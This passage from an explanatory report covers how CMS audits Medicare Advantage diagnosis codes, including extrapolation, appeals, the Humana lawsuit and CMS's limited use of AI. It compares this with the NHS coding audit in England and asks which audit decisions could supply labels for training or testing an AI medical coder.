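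Earlier auditors had another reason to accept doubtful codes. They could read only the records that plans sent and couldn't query the physician, so CMS told them to make some assumptions in the plans' favour, according to its *Payment Year 2013 MA Contract-Specific RADV Payment Error Calculation Methodology* (2025). CMS has since decided that this sometimes produced results inconsistent with the coding guidelines and doesn't intend to do it again, so a record that passed under the old instructions could fail without them.

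### From failed codes to a repayment

For each member in the sample, CMS recalculates the risk score and payment from the diagnoses its coders found, then subtracts the new payment from the old one. It adds up these differences, and the plan owes the total if it is above zero.

CMS can also extrapolate, which means using the sample to estimate the overpayment for every member who was eligible for it. It first checks that the average fall in risk score is unlikely to be a chance result, using the lower end of a 90% confidence interval:

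lower limit = average fall − t × √[((N − n) ÷ N) × (s² ÷ n)]

Here, n is the number of members in the sample, N is the number eligible to be sampled, s is the standard deviation of the changes in score, and t is a standard statistical value that depends on the sample size. If the lower limit is above zero, CMS multiplies the average fall in score by the sum of the eligible members' payment rates.

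Suppose a plan has 5,000 eligible members, each with a payment rate of $12,000 a year at a risk score of 1.0. In a sample of 100, scores fall by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. With t at 1.66, the lower limit is about 0.017, so CMS could extrapolate:

sample only: 0.05 × 100 × $12,000 = $60,000

extrapolated: 0.05 × 5,000 × $12,000 = $3,000,000

CMS gives plans little credit for missing codes in the audit. If coders find a condition the plan never submitted, CMS counts it only when it belongs to the same hierarchy as an audited HCC, such as a more severe form of the same disease. Even then, it can only reduce what the plan owes, so a plan that had undercoded its members would receive no extra payment.

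A plan has 60 days to appeal against the coders' findings or the payment calculation, according to CMS's *Risk Adjustment Data Validation Questions and Answers* (2026). It can't appeal against a refusal to credit an extra HCC. The appeal begins with a reconsideration, then goes to a hearing officer and finally to the head of CMS. All three stages take place within CMS, which would receive the repayment, but a plan can go to court afterwards.

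### The legal dispute and the use of AI

The 2023 rule allowed extrapolation and dropped the "fee-for-service adjuster", an allowance for coding errors in traditional Medicare. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 25 September 2025 in a case brought by the insurer Humana, as Becker's *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule* reports. The court ruled on procedure and didn't decide whether the rule was sound, according to Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 rule CMS RADV audits*.

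The case for an adjuster depends on how Medicare sets the value of a diagnosis. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record an illness for 100 people, but 10 of them don't have it. If each real case adds $5,000 in costs, the average across the 100 records is $4,500, and the formula pays that amount. A private plan that keeps only valid codes would receive $4,500 for each patient whose illness costs $5,000. Codes missing from traditional Medicare's records have the opposite effect, so looking only at false codes can't settle the argument.

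CMS holds that a plan can't keep payment for an unsupported code. In *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2023), which contains the rule, the agency calls this a longstanding principle that the rule didn't change. The audits have therefore continued without the rule.

The government appealed in November 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*. A scheduling order in the Fifth Circuit's *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026) set oral argument for 5 October 2026, and the appeal still appears undecided. For now, CMS plans to collect only the overpayments for members in the 2024 sample, but reserves the right to collect extrapolated amounts later if the law allows.

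On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed further changes to the audits. It estimates they could bring in an average of about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the changes aren't yet in force.

CMS has also become more cautious about AI. According to RISE's *CMS update*, CMS announced in May 2025 that it would hire 2,000 coders and use AI to catch up on audits for 2018 to 2024. In January 2026 it still planned to buy an AI tool to help its coders, but promised to test it fully first. CMS's *Update Status MA RADV Audits* (2026) says human certified coders will make every coding decision that could lead to an overpayment finding.

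That promise covers decisions against a plan, so it might still allow software to confirm a supported code without human review. CMS, however, describes the tool only as support for human reviewers. Under the August instructions for the 2024 audits, models help choose the members, and certified coders review their records.

### The English alternative

Payments to NHS hospitals in England also depend on codes, but the hospitals' routine coding audit measures accuracy in both directions. Under NHS data security and protection rules, each hospital organisation, or trust, arranges a yearly audit by an approved clinical coding auditor. For an acute trust, the usual minimum sample is 200 episodes, each covering a patient's time under one consultant.

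The auditor compares the codes with the patient's notes and the national coding standards, and records codes that are wrong, missing or unnecessary. The auditor also separates the coder's mistakes from problems in the documentation. The trust then compares its share of correct codes with two sets of thresholds.

| Type of code | Standard met | Standard exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Primary diagnosis | 90% | 95% |
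| Secondary diagnoses | 80% | 90% |
| Primary procedure | 90% | 95% |
| Secondary procedures | 80% | 90% |

The lower thresholds for secondary codes are reasonable because coders disagree more about which secondary conditions to record. But a trust can meet the standard with a fifth of its secondary diagnoses coded incorrectly, so passing doesn't make all its codes suitable as reference labels.

A sample of 200 also makes a narrow miss hard to judge. A trust whose true accuracy on primary diagnoses was 88% would reach 90% by chance in about one audit in five. The auditor can see the original codes, which probably raises agreement.

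The auditor may work for the trust, which would prefer to pass the audit. But the audit result doesn't directly decide the payment for each case, so the auditor has less reason than a hospital's coder or an insurer's reviewer to favour a particular code.

### Which decisions could train or test an AI coder

The English method is the most useful model for general reference labels because the auditor looks for missing codes as well as wrong ones and reads more than the discharge summary. Developers would need the corrected codes for each record, not just the trust's percentage. An American version would have to use ICD-10-CM. Developers could reduce bias by choosing records at random and hiring auditors from outside the hospital, who should code at least part of the sample before seeing the hospital's codes.

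RADV decisions could help an AI coder learn to judge whether a record supports a diagnosis, since certified coders make them under public rules. But the decisions would make poor labels for a complete list of codes. The auditors check HCCs, which are broader than codes, and only those the plan was paid for. An AI coder trained on their decisions would learn much more about removing unsupported codes than about finding missing ones.

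The sample also exaggerates how often codes fail. Suppose 20% of HCCs are unsupported among the quarter of members most likely to fail an audit, and 4% are unsupported among everyone else. If both groups have the same number of HCCs per member, the overall rate is 8%:

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%

If an AI coder were trained only on the audited group, the failure rate in its training data would be two and a half times too high. Developers couldn't correct this by giving some audited members more weight, because the sample contains nobody from the other group.

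An HCC can fail even when the diagnosis was correct. CMS also records a failure when a plan sends no valid record, for example because a signature is missing. Before using the results as labels, developers would have to separate these cases from those in which a coder read a valid record and found no support for the diagnosis.

If a hospital keeps the original notes, the query and the physician's reply, developers can use them to teach software when to ask for more information. They shouldn't treat the final code as the right answer to the original notes. In the sepsis example, the coder had only "pneumonia" until the physician replied, so an AI coder that added sepsis straight away would have been guessing. The hospital's choice of queries would still bias these records towards codes that raise payment.

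An insurer's denials are the weakest source of labels, because reviewers have little reason to challenge a code that doesn't affect payment or to add one that would increase it. Labels from sepsis denials would also mix cases where the physician never made the diagnosis with cases where the insurer used a different definition of sepsis. Developers could use denials only if they knew the insurer's criteria and the reason for each decision.

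Decisions from independent appeal judges are more trustworthy because both sides can present evidence and the judge has to give reasons. There are too few of them to train an AI coder, and they overrepresent expensive, difficult cases that neither side was willing to drop. They would work better as a small test of whether software can recognise a real dispute and identify the rule or clinical definition behind it.
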